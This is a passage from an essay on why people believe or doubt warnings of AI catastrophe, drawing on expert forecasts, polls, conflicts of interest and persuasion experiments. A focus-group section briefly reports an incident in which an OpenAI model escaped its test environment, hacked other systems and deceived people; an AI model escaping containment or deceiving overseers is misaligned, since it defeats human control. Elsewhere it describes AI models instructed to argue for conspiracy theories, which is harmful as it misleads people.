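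In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regular surveys of a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for May and June 2026. Panel members estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then. The table shows the experts' median answers.

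| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

So one person could truthfully report that experts put the risk at 2 per cent and another that they put it at 10. Neither figure estimates the probability of the extreme AI risk claim, because a disaster could kill a billion people without ending humanity, and AI could take control without killing anyone. The panel also considered smaller disasters, which kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster, someone with a good forecasting record, gave a 70 per cent chance of one by 2050. The median expert gave 62 per cent and the public gave 35.

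### The accusation that warnings are advertising

Evidence about an expert's interests is often the easiest of Goldman's five kinds for a novice to find. He cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, but a gap this large is a good reason to check who funded the research.

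Many people suspect that AI companies warn of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, or because it distracts governments from harms that are already happening. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, makes the second accusation and compares AI executives to the American tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence against cigarettes by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have a new method and talk about speculative future dangers so that present ones look small. In March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating a law on AI, some of these executives called for a pause in developing new models, but none of them did pause. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the executives' language about extinction and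 praising voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken much of the law.

These events fit the accusation but don't establish the motive. An executive who sincerely feared AI might still refuse to pause alone if he thought his rivals would carry on. Kayser-Bril himself thinks the executives more likely noticed how well the message worked than planned the strategy together. His history also contains a point against the accusation, since tobacco companies, and later the nuclear industry, played down the dangers of their products because they expected lower sales or more regulation otherwise.

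The usual reply is that warnings invite regulation. Lovely notes that Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill. This makes it less likely that they were warning of danger to get strict rules that would burden smaller competitors. But their opposition is consistent with Kayser-Bril's argument, since a company trying to avoid binding rules would both talk about distant dangers and oppose the bill.

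Warnings can be risky for a company. In 2026 Anthropic voluntarily withheld a model called Mythos. That June, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of the company's later models. Whatever prompted the order, a company that calls its own products dangerous makes such orders easier to justify.

### How motive changes the false-report rate

A motive matters because it changes how often a person would warn of a danger that did not exist. Suppose an expert with nothing at stake would give a warning 60 per cent of the time if a danger were real and 10 per cent of the time, through honest error, if it were not. His warning then has a likelihood ratio of 6.

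Now suppose fear helps to sell the expert's product, and whenever he isn't honestly worried there is an even chance that he will warn people anyway. If the danger were real, he would warn 80 per cent of the time, which is the original 60 plus half of the remaining 40. If there were no danger, he would warn 55 per cent of the time, which is the original 10 plus half of the remaining 90. He would be only about 1.5 times as likely to warn when the danger was real as when it wasn't, down from 6 times, even though most of his warnings when the danger was real would be sincere.

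People usually give an expert's warning more weight if he would lose his job for giving it. They are right to do so only if that risk deters mistaken warnings more than correct ones. For example, an expert with nothing to lose might warn 60 per cent of the time when a danger is real and 10 per cent of the time when it is not, a ratio of 6. If the risk of losing his job stopped half of each kind of warning, the rates would fall to 30 and 5 per cent, and the ratio would still be 6. But people with a lot to lose tend to check their reasons first, and mistaken reasons are more likely to fail the check. If the risk stopped half of his correct warnings and nine-tenths of his mistaken ones, the rates would be 30 and 1 per cent, and the ratio would rise to 30.

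| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains by warning | 80% | 55% | 1.5 | 1.4% |
| Has nothing at stake | 60% | 10% | 6 | 6% |
| Loses by warning, and the cost deters all warnings equally | 30% | 5% | 6 | 6% |
| Loses by warning, and the cost deters mistaken warnings more | 30% | 1% | 30 | 23% |

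The same reasoning applies to reassurance. If someone who sells AI would call it safe whether or not it was, hearing them say so should hardly change anyone's mind.

### Company heads, academics and people who resign

Most heads of large technology companies don't act as though warnings of extinction were good advertising. Lovely collected their public statements in late 2024 and found that Elon Musk was the only current head who had said outright that AI threatened humanity's existence. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. According to a book Lovely cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do harm.

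A new company with no products may have different incentives. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Later that year he helped found OpenAI, which presented itself as a safer place to build it. By November 2023, OpenAI had a successful product to sell, and Altman said he didn't think we would all go extinct.

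One of Lovely's readers pointed out that this is how someone would behave if he had exaggerated the danger to raise money and then dropped the subject when safety became expensive. Lovely largely agreed that some people have exploited these fears, but guessed that Altman believed what he wrote in 2015. Altman's views may also have changed as the technology developed. Either way, his 2015 warning should carry less weight than the same warning would today, when he has more to lose by giving it.

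Academics usually have less money at stake. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, stayed out of the big technology companies and has become one of the most prominent people warning of extinction. But academics also want attention and research grants. Goldman warns that a whole field may exaggerate its findings to attract funding, and this bias is hard for outsiders to detect because colleagues who share it will confirm one another's work. Safety researchers have an interest in AI being seen as dangerous, because they would have less to do if it were safe. Researchers who build AI have the opposite interest, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that those working in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks.

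The people who study expert opinion have interests too. AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and O'Donovan and colleagues began their survey with an interest in making AI research more democratic. These interests may help explain why AI Impacts asked for the probability of extinction while O'Donovan and colleagues asked for people's greatest worry, but they don't show that the numbers are wrong.

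Employees who resign to speak about the risks give up the most, so they are the least likely to be advertising. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the risks, but he was 75 and near the end of his career, so he gave up less than a young engineer would. Resigning is also much better evidence that a person is sincere than that he is right. If a company employs 1,000 researchers, and 1 per cent of them would become alarmed enough to leave even if there were no danger, about ten will leave, and all ten may be honest and brave. To judge their warning, a listener needs to know how many researchers resigned, out of how many, and what they knew that their colleagues didn't.

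### Public trust in AI scientists

Americans have much less confidence in AI scientists than in other scientists, and they doubt AI scientists' motives more than their ability. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a national panel about scientists in November 2023 and February 2024. About half of the 1,555 people in the February survey answered questions about scientists who study AI. The table shows how many agreed with each statement, and its last row shows how many had a lot or a great deal of trust.

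| | Scientists in general | Climate scientists | AI scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are competent | 70% | 62% | 49% |
| They are trustworthy | 59% | 54% | 28% |
| They share my values | 36% | 38% | 15% |
| I trust them to act in the interest of people like me | 36% | 39% | 12% |

The gap between perceived competence and perceived trustworthiness is 21 points for AI scientists, compared with only 8 for climate scientists. When asked whether AI scientists shared their values, 35 per cent said no and about half took neither side, so not everyone who withheld agreement was hostile.

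The most recent survey, in 2025, found no significant improvement even though AI had become more common in everyday life, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*. Political views predicted opinions of AI scientists much less well than opinions of climate scientists, so party loyalty probably isn't the main reason for the distrust. In *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) trace the difference mainly to a belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. In the 2024 results, 59 per cent of people held that belief and only 9 per cent rejected it.

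This kind of distrust doesn't necessarily lead people to dismiss a warning. Someone who thinks AI scientists are careless has good reason to doubt their promises that AI will be safe, and may find it believable that they could lose control of what they build.

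## What studies of AI warnings have found

People who warn of an AI catastrophe may meet less disbelief than they expect. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found that 38 per cent of American adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. A quarter were unconcerned.

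### How many people already expect extinction

Other polls give different figures because they asked different questions. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) covers a September poll in which 63 per cent feared that AI could end humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day and probably about the same poll, reports that about two-thirds of people see a moderate risk. When the polling company YouGov asked about technology in general, 41 per cent were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

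| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Common Dreams | They fear that AI could end humanity | 63% |
| YouGov | They are concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |

All four figures could be accurate, because someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may well be concerned about it and still call it unlikely. But none of the questions measures acceptance of the extreme AI risk claim. A voter who gives extinction a 30 per cent chance accepts that claim, though she may not call extinction likely. Someone who says she is "somewhat concerned" may mean only that she can't rule extinction out. The share of Americans who accept the claim is therefore probably between 27 and 73 per cent.

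Naming a danger also seems to make people more worried about it. In an older YouGov poll, 43 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. When the pollsters then named possible causes, several of them, including AI, each worried more people than that. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears that AI will end the human race must also fear that something will. A friend who warns about AI also names the cause, so his listener may be more likely to agree with him than to raise the subject herself.

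In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, covered by Android Central, most people thought AI would destroy humanity one day, but 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. More than one person in ten must have given both answers, which are hard to reconcile. They might have been thinking of people using a fairly stupid AI to do something terrible, or they might have answered each question without remembering the other.

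Concern about AI ending humanity has also grown among American liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026 the figure was 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. AI improved greatly over those three years for both groups, so its progress can't fully explain why only liberals became more concerned. Liberals may have heard different warnings, or had more trust in the people who gave them.

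Working in technology makes little difference to whether people fear human extinction. In the YouGov survey about technology in general, 43 per cent of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, and 51 per cent were not. Among everyone surveyed, 41 per cent were concerned. A listener with one worried friend in technology could easily have another who isn't worried, and she has no obvious reason to believe the first over the second.

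### Why the worry ranks so low

In the poll reported by The Argument, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Twenty-five per cent of voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction but left it out of their top two, while about 2 per cent thought extinction likely and included it. So roughly 7 per cent of the voters who expected extinction gave AI high priority, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest. Rounding makes both figures uncertain, but expecting extinction made little difference to how voters ranked AI.

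Other polls show a similar ranking. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities shortly before the November elections. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes another survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. The pattern extends beyond the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

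People may doubt warnings of AI catastrophe because they don't expect AI to harm them personally. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. Of these, 48.6 per cent thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1 per cent thought it would be that risky for themselves. The researchers did not ask about extinction, which would kill the respondents too. People who see a grave risk to society but little to themselves must be thinking of a lesser harm, or of a disaster after their own deaths.

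The Argument's headline claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Voters could name only their top two issues, so one who ranked AI third, behind concerns such as the price of food, looks the same as one who never thinks about it. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Although it is easy to support a rule in a poll, the answers suggest that many Americans think the danger is real and want the government to deal with it while they worry about other things.

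These people accept the warning but carry on as before, so a speaker who gives them more evidence of the danger is addressing a doubt they don't have.

### Agreeing with the extinction statement

Pollsters have also asked people whether they agree with the one-sentence statement that AI scientists and company heads signed in 2023. It calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* collects several results. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed, while in 2024 only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

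People could reject this sentence for several reasons, which a poll that records only agreement or disagreement can't distinguish. Some may think that AI can't cause extinction. Others may think it could but find the comparison with nuclear war absurd. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adults to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 55 per cent picked nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic. Someone who considers AI a far less likely cause than these could accept that it is dangerous and still object to giving it equal standing. Still others may distrust the company heads who signed, suspecting that they want attention or favourable laws.

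Agreement is just as ambiguous, because the 70 per cent who agreed in 2023 may not have shared the signatories' estimate of the danger. A person who gives extinction a 1 in 1,000 chance can still sensibly want governments to work on preventing it.

### Five hundred people and eleven arguments

Experiments can show whether people change their minds after a warning. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls that AI Impacts ran in 2024 with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave a second estimate.

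Participants' first estimates of the risk had a mean of 24 per cent and a median of 11 per cent. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. On these numbers, ordinary people are more pessimistic than the experts whose warnings they are said to reject.

People's estimates of the risk of extinction may be unreliable. People who chose from a set of ranges gave substantially lower estimates than people who typed a number or moved a slider, probably because the buttons for "less than 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent" made low answers seem normal. One reader doubted that the median person could really expect a one in nine chance of extinction, because the world would then look quite different. Some voters expect extinction but don't rank AI among their main concerns, which somewhat supports this doubt, though people also neglect risks they sincerely believe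 in, such as those from smoking.

Of the 500 people in the main round, about 100 (20 per cent) raised their estimate after reading an argument, 75 (15 per cent) lowered it, and 325 (65 per cent) didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the people who changed their estimates had chosen a direction by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 per cent of the time. So the arguments may have had a small effect, but the evidence is weak.

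AI Impacts included a control among the eleven arguments. It presented the control as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. The control was among the three arguments least effective at raising people's estimates of the danger, as expected, but people rated it the third most compelling. Some may have found the claim about music convincing, but the ratings are still a poor guide to whether an argument changed anyone's mind about the danger. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their estimate from 26 per cent to zero.

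Counterarguments made more difference. In an early round, the researchers printed them below each argument. Of the 40 people who took part, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. The sample was small, but the result is relevant to ordinary conversation, because a listener can usually think of an objection or has read one. The poll did not include replies to the counterarguments, which a friend could offer in conversation.

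### Why expert opinion did worst

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective of the eleven arguments at raising estimates of the risk. AI Impacts found this interesting because people worried about AI often cite experts in public. The result seems to suggest that listeners discount experts on this subject, but there is a simpler explanation.

The argument told people that experts give substantial credence to human extinction, with 5 per cent as the example. This was below both the mean and the median of the participants' own estimates. A person who had started at 24 per cent and trusted experts would therefore have had reason to become less worried. With the 30 per cent weight from the earlier averaging example, she should move to

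0.7 × 24 + 0.3 × 5 = 18.3 per cent.

A starting estimate of 11 per cent would fall to 9.2 per cent, while one of 2 per cent would rise to 2.9 per cent. If the argument had cited an expert who said 50 per cent, the same deference would have raised the 11 per cent estimate to 31.8 per cent.

The fall could come from anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it, sometimes even when they know the number is irrelevant. Here the number was relevant, so the fall could also come from a reasonable respect for experts, or from both. Participants may also have mistaken the experts' 5 per cent for an answer to the same question, when it covered only extinction and the question also covered substantial disempowerment.

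Changes in the estimates of people who started below 5 per cent could help distinguish deference from distrust. These people should have raised their estimates if they deferred to experts or anchored on the expert's figure, but kept or lowered them if they took an expert's warning as a sign of exaggeration. AI Impacts has published the answers, so anyone can check. But only about 45 people in the main round would have read each argument, and fewer began below 5 per cent, so a convincing test needs a larger poll that varies the expert's figure.

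In the climate experiment by Orchinik and colleagues, belief rose with the share of scientists who agreed, which also gives some reason to doubt that people generally resist expert opinion. A warning that cites experts may fail to alarm people simply because they are already more worried than the experts.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human failings, such as people misusing destructive tools or events moving too fast to control. Arguments about dangerous new agents came next. This fits the Quinnipiac University poll, in which 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own. A listener who rejects the idea that a machine could turn on its makers may still accept that a government or a terrorist could use one to kill many people.

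### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants. The researchers randomly assigned some people to read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. They recruited Americans for all three experiments and added 1,500 British participants to the second.

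The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Compared with the control group, ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7 and 6 per cent of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, ratings rose by 0.31 points, but the rise was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

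Warnings therefore have a small effect on average, but it is unclear what they led people to believe. The question asked how likely AI was to cause each problem "or be capable of causing" it, so someone could give a higher answer after deciding that AI would be able to kill everyone, without thinking it much more likely to do so. The researchers also realised after the first experiment that people might be combining how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be. Participants read headlines with no particular source, and a single survey can't show whether the effect lasted beyond that day.

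Participants thought AI much more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but rated the two about equal in impact if they happened. This is surprising, since human extinction is obviously worse than biased software. Participants may have rated immediate harms so high that the scale left little room to rate extinction higher, or they may have pictured something much milder than everyone dying when they read about existential risks. If they pictured something milder, pollsters are counting some people as believing or rejecting a warning they have not understood.

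The researchers mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as critics of the AI companies often claim. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of 10, but this difference did not appear in the third, larger experiment. These results are a good reason to doubt that the warnings distract the public, but they provide little evidence about politicians, whom companies lobby directly and who can pass only a limited number of laws in a year.

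### An evening at Harvard

The largest changes of mind came from an audience that heard the argument at length. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarised his case in about 13 minutes, then discussed it for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and took audience questions. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 people completed anonymous surveys before and after the event, estimating the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

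The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the study used the midpoint of each, so the median moved up by only one range, from 40 to 60 per cent to the next. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, 6 chose a lower one, and 54 chose the same one.

How much people changed depended on how much they had heard before. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all.

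| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this pattern if people were weighing the arguments, because someone who already knows an argument has taken it into account and should not change her view when she hears it again. But newcomers are also the least able to spot a weak step, so an impressive speaker might have changed their views just as much with a bad argument. The experts may have been harder to fool or more set in their opinions. With only ten experts, two of whom changed their views, we can't tell which is true, or even whether experts in general would become less worried.

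The study had no random assignment and no comparison group that took the survey twice without hearing the talk. People chose to attend, and may have felt some pressure to agree with what they had just heard. Forty others answered only the first survey, and some may have left because the talk didn't impress them. Soares and Kestin, the two people responsible for the event, also measured its success and wrote up the study. They acknowledge most of these limits. The study does show that large changes in survey answers can accompany an hour of argument among people willing to listen to it.

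The newcomers also became more confident, by 0.80 points on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.30 for the whole audience. That is a little worrying, because someone who has just heard their first arguments on a difficult subject should usually expect to hear some good objections later.

### Company heads and a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the results of focus groups that compared two ways of making AI catastrophe believable. The research firm ran the groups in the summer of 2026 to find messages that would win support for AI safety rules. It held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, and participants turned a dial to show how they felt about what they were hearing.

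In July the script told people to worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most people hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the future dangers, which had sounded like scaremongering in July, no longer seemed implausible.

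The difference makes sense because a warning is weaker evidence when the speaker may gain by giving it. In a Quinnipiac University poll, nearly three-quarters of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Listeners don't have to rely on those leaders' honesty when they can check an incident themselves. The incident also bears directly on one step of the argument, since listeners may have doubted that an AI would do such a thing unless somebody told it to.

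An AI's escape during one test can't establish the later steps toward catastrophe. Campaigners also pick the most alarming incident they can find, so listeners should ask how many other tests ended without trouble. An incident can increase people's estimate of the probability of catastrophe much more than it increases the actual probability.

The comparison is also weak. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it changed more than the company heads. The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that AI is dehumanising. The firm published neither scores nor the number of participants, so readers cannot check its claim that the effect was "sizable".

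People in the July groups supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners for the rules may not need to convince anyone about extinction. People were also unmoved by a script in favour of rapid progress, and disbelieved many of its claims about enormous improvements in health, food production and the economy. Their doubts about catastrophe may therefore come from a general suspicion of enormous claims rather than a special unwillingness to think about death.

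### Messages that make people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations trying to win public support for action on AI, argue that people avoid the thought of death, and that warnings of extinction make them defensive by reminding them of their own mortality. They add that people underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. For these reasons they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction.

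In October 2025, researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans to learn which of 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

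Forcing people to choose between messages avoids a common problem with ratings, which is that people rate everything as important. But it shows only which messages do better than others. A person could find all 18 messages moving and still choose warnings about jobs every time, because she may lose hers next year. So the result can't show that warnings of extinction have no effect, let alone that they put people off.

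Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. The average for the mental health theme was clearly negative, but it would have been about zero without one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. One badly worded message could have lowered the extinction theme's average in the same way.

The test also doesn't support the fear-of-death explanation over simpler ones. People who think extinction is unlikely would rank it last without being defensive, and so would people who think it is likely but don't see how a petition would help. To separate these reasons, researchers would have to ask people how likely they think extinction is and then compare those who gave the same answer. The Argument's poll suggests this would be worthwhile, since voters who called extinction likely were barely more inclined than others to make AI a priority.

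The result gives a campaigner who wants signatures some reason to talk about jobs, but a friend who wants to be believed about extinction learns very little from it, because people can sign a petition about jobs without changing their minds about whether AI may kill them.

### Nobody tested a friend's warning

None of these studies tested a warning from someone the listener already knew and trusted. Participants read anonymous arguments and headlines, heard about famous businessmen, or listened to an author most of them had presumably never met. None of the polls asked the same people whether they would accept a technical friend's word about a computer and about the end of humanity. Reports from speakers such as Häggström are therefore still the main evidence that people who trust a friend's technical knowledge doubt that friend's warnings of AI catastrophe.

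It is hard to guess what a test would find. A friend can answer objections, and may have a record of good judgment that a headline lacks. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s in which voters were influenced mainly by talking to respected people in their own communities. But a friend may have less authority on this subject than a stranger with a relevant job. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, the sources Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies and independent technology journalists, though one in five trusted nobody.

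A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could recruit pairs of friends in which one is good with computers and worried about AI, and ask the other, the listener, how likely catastrophe is and how much she trusts her friend on various subjects. They could then randomly assign listeners to hear the warning from their friend or, in the same words, from a stranger with the same qualifications. Some of the friends would instead make a surprising claim about computers that the listener had thought equally improbable. If listeners doubted both of these claims equally when they came from friends, their doubt about AI would come from how improbable the warning sounds. If they believed the claim about computers but not the warning, their doubt would come from where they think their friends' competence ends, or from something particular to the subject of AI. Asking them again a month later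 would show whether the effect of either claim had lasted and whether they still trusted their friends about computers.

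## How to warn so that listeners have good reason to believe

Someone who wants others to believe a warning about AI can try to make the claim seem less improbable, show that he would be unlikely to make it if it were false, or offer evidence that doesn't depend on his word. There are at least seven ways to do these things, but some would help a speaker who was wrong just as much as one who was right.

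### A test for honest persuasion

Suppose a speaker's way of talking convinces six in ten listeners, whether what he says is true or false. Then the fact that it convinced you is no evidence for his claim. So an honest speaker should ask of any method of persuasion whether it would work equally well if he were wrong.

An argument can persuade people without giving them good reason to believe it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI model. The researchers had told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. In the first of four experiments, the model was free to lie. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. People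 rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger, although an automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false.

In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate information. Its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but its arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it made no real attempt to do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented the facts. It still persuaded some people of false theories, apparently by selecting facts that were true but misleading.

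A rule against lying therefore helps, but not enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speaker who says only true things convinces 60 per cent of listeners when his claim is true and 25 per cent when it is false. The ratio is 2.4, so being convinced would raise a listener's probability that the claim is true from 10 to 21 per cent. The speaker can raise the ratio by volunteering the facts that count against his claim, since a false claim usually has more of them.

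Listeners also have less reason than before to be impressed by a well-made case, because anyone can now use AI to get a polished argument for almost anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI persuades people better than expert humans do in written conversation.

The test applies only to whatever changes the listener's belief. *Can arguments change minds?* (Dutilh Novaes, 2023) describes two stages that come before a person considers an argument. The person has to notice the speaker and then decide he is worth listening to. Plain words and good manners help at both stages, whether or not the claim is true. A speaker can use them honestly as long as he then gives the listener something to judge.

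### Arguing instead of asking for trust

A listener who doesn't trust her brother's judgment about the future of humanity may still be able to follow his reasoning. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) explains why his reasoning can persuade her. The paper argues that people are always somewhat on guard against misinformation, much as pedestrians on a crowded street trust one another but still watch where everyone is going. People are vigilant about both who is speaking and what he says.

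In one of their examples, Barbara believes that her friend Steve has a new girlfriend, but Andy doubts it. Instead of insisting, Barbara mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy will probably believe her about the visits, and he can draw the conclusion himself. An engineer can do the same with his sister. If he tells her that nobody writes a modern AI system's behaviour line by line, she may believe him and then work out for herself why such a system might be hard to control.

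Reasons seem to matter more than charm when people change their minds in conversation. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), an AI model argued against conspiracy theories that people believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version, but by only 3.8 when the researchers told the model to persuade people without evidence or reasoning. The effect did not clearly change when the researchers warned people that the model would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or halved the length of the model's replies, though the experiment could have missed differences smaller than six or seven points. Even people with little trust in AI changed their beliefs considerably.

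This is encouraging for a speaker with little credibility, but he can't expect the same success. Much evidence contradicts most popular conspiracy theories, and the model could cite more of it than any friend could. The argument for an AI catastrophe depends largely on forecasts. In the second experiment, people who had previously heard counterarguments they thought were weak changed their beliefs less. A friend who argues badly for AI risk may therefore make his listeners harder for the next person to persuade.

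Some listeners have a good reason to ignore even a strong argument. In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history, and finding him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed devastating, and the replies to them seemed just as good. He broke out of this cycle only by reading other cranks, whose theories were equally convincing but could not all be true. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, so he would believe the professors and stop listening to arguments. This policy, which he calls epistemic learned helplessness, follows the same logic as the test for honest persuasion.

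A sister who says "I can't see what's wrong with that, but I don't believe it" may be following this policy, and may be wise to. Alexander suspects that clever engineers are easier to talk into extreme views than most people, because no one has ever misled them with an argument they couldn't handle. If Alexander is right, the speaker's intelligence is little reassurance that he hasn't been talked into an extreme view himself.

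A policy of ignoring arguments requires experts to defer to instead. Historians agree that Velikovsky was wrong, whereas the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent for human extinction or something similarly bad. A listener who ignores all arguments and defers to the researchers will end up at a few per cent rather than zero. Alexander says that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument was right, but his reasoning only supports treating the argument as no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1), which would leave his prior unchanged. He follows the policy only for notoriously deceptive arguments on subjects he knows little about, and he is glad that some people don't follow it, since only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

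The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who worked with Sperber on vigilance, thinks our main failing is being too sceptical of claims that don't fit what we already think, according to Carroll's (2023) summary in *Hugo Mercier on Reasoning and Skepticism*. In *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier argues that the defences that protect us from harmful beliefs also normally let us change our minds when the evidence is good.

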